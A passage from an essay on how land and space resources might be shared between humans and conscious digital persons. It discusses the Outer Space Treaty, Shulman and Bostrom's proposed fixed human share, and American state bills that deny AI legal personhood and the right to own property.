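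The treaty is less clear about minerals. In 2015 the United States passed a law that lets its citizens own what they extract from an asteroid, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. As The Space Review explains, defenders of these laws borrow Locke's example of the fisherman and his catch. The comparison is doubtful, because fish can replenish their numbers, unlike the ice in a lunar crater. A firm that mined an entire small asteroid would also have effectively appropriated a celestial body.

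Cheney (2020), in *Sovereignty, Jurisdiction, and Property in Outer Space*, finds that states are splitting into three groups over space resources. One, led by the United States and Luxembourg, accepts national laws. Another, led by Russia, objects to countries legislating on their own. A smaller group looks to the Moon Agreement of 1979, which few countries have joined. Cheney thinks property in space resources is possible within the Outer Space Treaty, but only if states cooperate. Bostrom and Shulman also want to supplement the treaty. If each miner kept what it dug up, digital persons could soon own nearly everything within reach.

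A human might still cite Article I, which calls the exploration and use of space "the province of all mankind", to argue that space belongs to our species. Milligan (2011), in *Property rights and the duty to extend human life*, discusses a similar idea about the Moon. He doubts that a shared human right to exclude others could withstand the vital interests of another party, "if such another party happened to exist". He thinks people claim the Moon for humanity to stop particular humans from taking it. Milligan does not mention digital minds, but they would be such a party, and they could cite Article I against a human company that tried to fence off a crater.

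### A fixed share

If humans cannot claim space by having been first, they need another reason for a permanent share of all resources. Shulman and Bostrom offer one in defending a compromise that gives humans 0.01%. They estimate that, to a utilitarian who wants the greatest total welfare, this compromise is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything, and that, to an ordinary human, it could be at least 90% as good as giving humans everything.

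The second estimate is based on an enormous future economy. If 8 billion humans divided 0.01% of the Sun's output, each would have about 5 terawatts, roughly a quarter of the power that all of humanity uses today. Most of what a person could want would take far less power than that.

The table scores each policy out of 100, on the simplifying assumption that (A) is worth nothing to the utilitarian and (B) is worth nothing to the ordinary human.

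| Policy | Value to a utilitarian | Value to an ordinary human |
|---|---|---|
| (A) Everything to humans | 0 | 100 |
| (B) Everything to super-beneficiaries | 100 | 0 |
| An even chance of (A) or (B) | 50 | 50 |
| (C) 0.01% to humans | 99.99 | 90 or more |
| 10% to humans | 90 | 90 to 100 |

Both sides do better under (C) than in a fight that each has an even chance of winning. Shulman and Bostrom add that (C) hedges against moral error, respects people's different values, and may be the most that either side can realistically get. None of these reasons depends on who came first, so they would also support a small share for digital persons if humans were the rich and numerous newcomers.

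Bostrom and Shulman tentatively propose three minimum levels for humanity, ordered from the strongest case to the weakest. The first is a fantastically good life for everybody. The second is at least one quadrillionth of the accessible universe for each person, which for 8 billion people comes to 0.0008%, less than a tenth of the share in (C). The third is a significant fraction, and the 10% is only their example of one.

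The reasoning behind (C) does little to support reserving 10% for humans. When the share rises from 0.01% to 10%, the utilitarian loses about ten points and the ordinary human gains at most ten, because she already has nearly everything she wants at 0.01%. Someone who favours the larger share needs a further reason, such as wanting humans to keep real influence over the future.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest one way to make the division easier. Utilitarians of this kind do not care where or when good lives exist, so their share could lie mostly in distant galaxies in the far future, and humans could have what is near. This makes sense as a deal between moral theories, but it does not help a digital person who needs electricity this week.

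Humans with different moral views would also make this compromise before any digital persons existed. Digital persons would not have agreed to it, which seems the most serious objection to making the share permanent. Bostrom and Shulman warn against making too many permanent choices early. They also point out that if wars and seizures of property happened as often as they have in the past, but at digital speed, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them in one lifetime. So humans have a strong reason to want a share that nobody can revoke, while digital persons have good reason to want it open to review. A share that changed with human needs would be easier to justify to both, though the diluted shares worked out earlier show how small an equal share could become.

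### A bar on owning anything

Humans could avoid dividing land and resources with digital persons by not letting them own property. Some American states already have laws that would have this effect, because an entity that is not a legal person cannot hold title to anything. Idaho's legislature decided in 2022 that AI could not be a legal person. Utah followed in 2024 with House Bill 249, which forbids the state's courts and agencies from recognizing AI, animals, plants, bodies of water or astronomical objects as legal persons.

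Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, is more explicit. It would declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from owning land, bank accounts or intellectual property, from running companies and from marrying. The bill went to a House committee and will lapse unless the legislature passes it before its session closes at the end of 2026.

These measures are reasonable for software that cannot be wronged. They stop a company from blaming its program for the harm it causes, and Ohio's bill would place responsibility on the people who make and use the system. But they apply to all AI, so they would still apply to a conscious digital person until legislators changed them, and she would have no vote. California similarly used one exclusion to support another. It barred Japanese immigrants from owning farmland because they could not become citizens, and they could not become citizens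 because of their race.

Digital persons could probably get around the bar. One could ask a human friend to hold land for her, as the Oyamas did within their family. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that, under existing American law, an AI could effectively control a company that has no human members. Lawmakers would have to close each loophole as it appeared, the way Californians did in 1920.

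None of the theories of being first supports a bar on digital persons owning property, since Locke's argument and first possession would both let them acquire it. Even if all existing human titles were perfect, that would be no reason to stop a digital person from buying a house from a willing seller. Under the bar, she would have to work for people who could keep everything she earned, which is very close to slavery. She would also have less reason to respect anyone else's property.

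Security is the only plausible ground. If nobody yet knew whether powerful digital persons were safe, humans might temporarily limit what those persons could control. Bostrom and Shulman accept some temporary restrictions on AIs for public safety, and add that the AIs may be owed compensation afterwards. A government could pay digital workers' wages into a trust and release the money once the danger had passed.

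In a similar arrangement, the United States government managed land and money in trust for hundreds of thousands of Native Americans, but kept such poor records that it could not tell many of them what they were owed. In 2009 it agreed to settle their lawsuit for $3.4 billion. Digital workers would need someone independent of the government, and preferably not human, to check the accounts.
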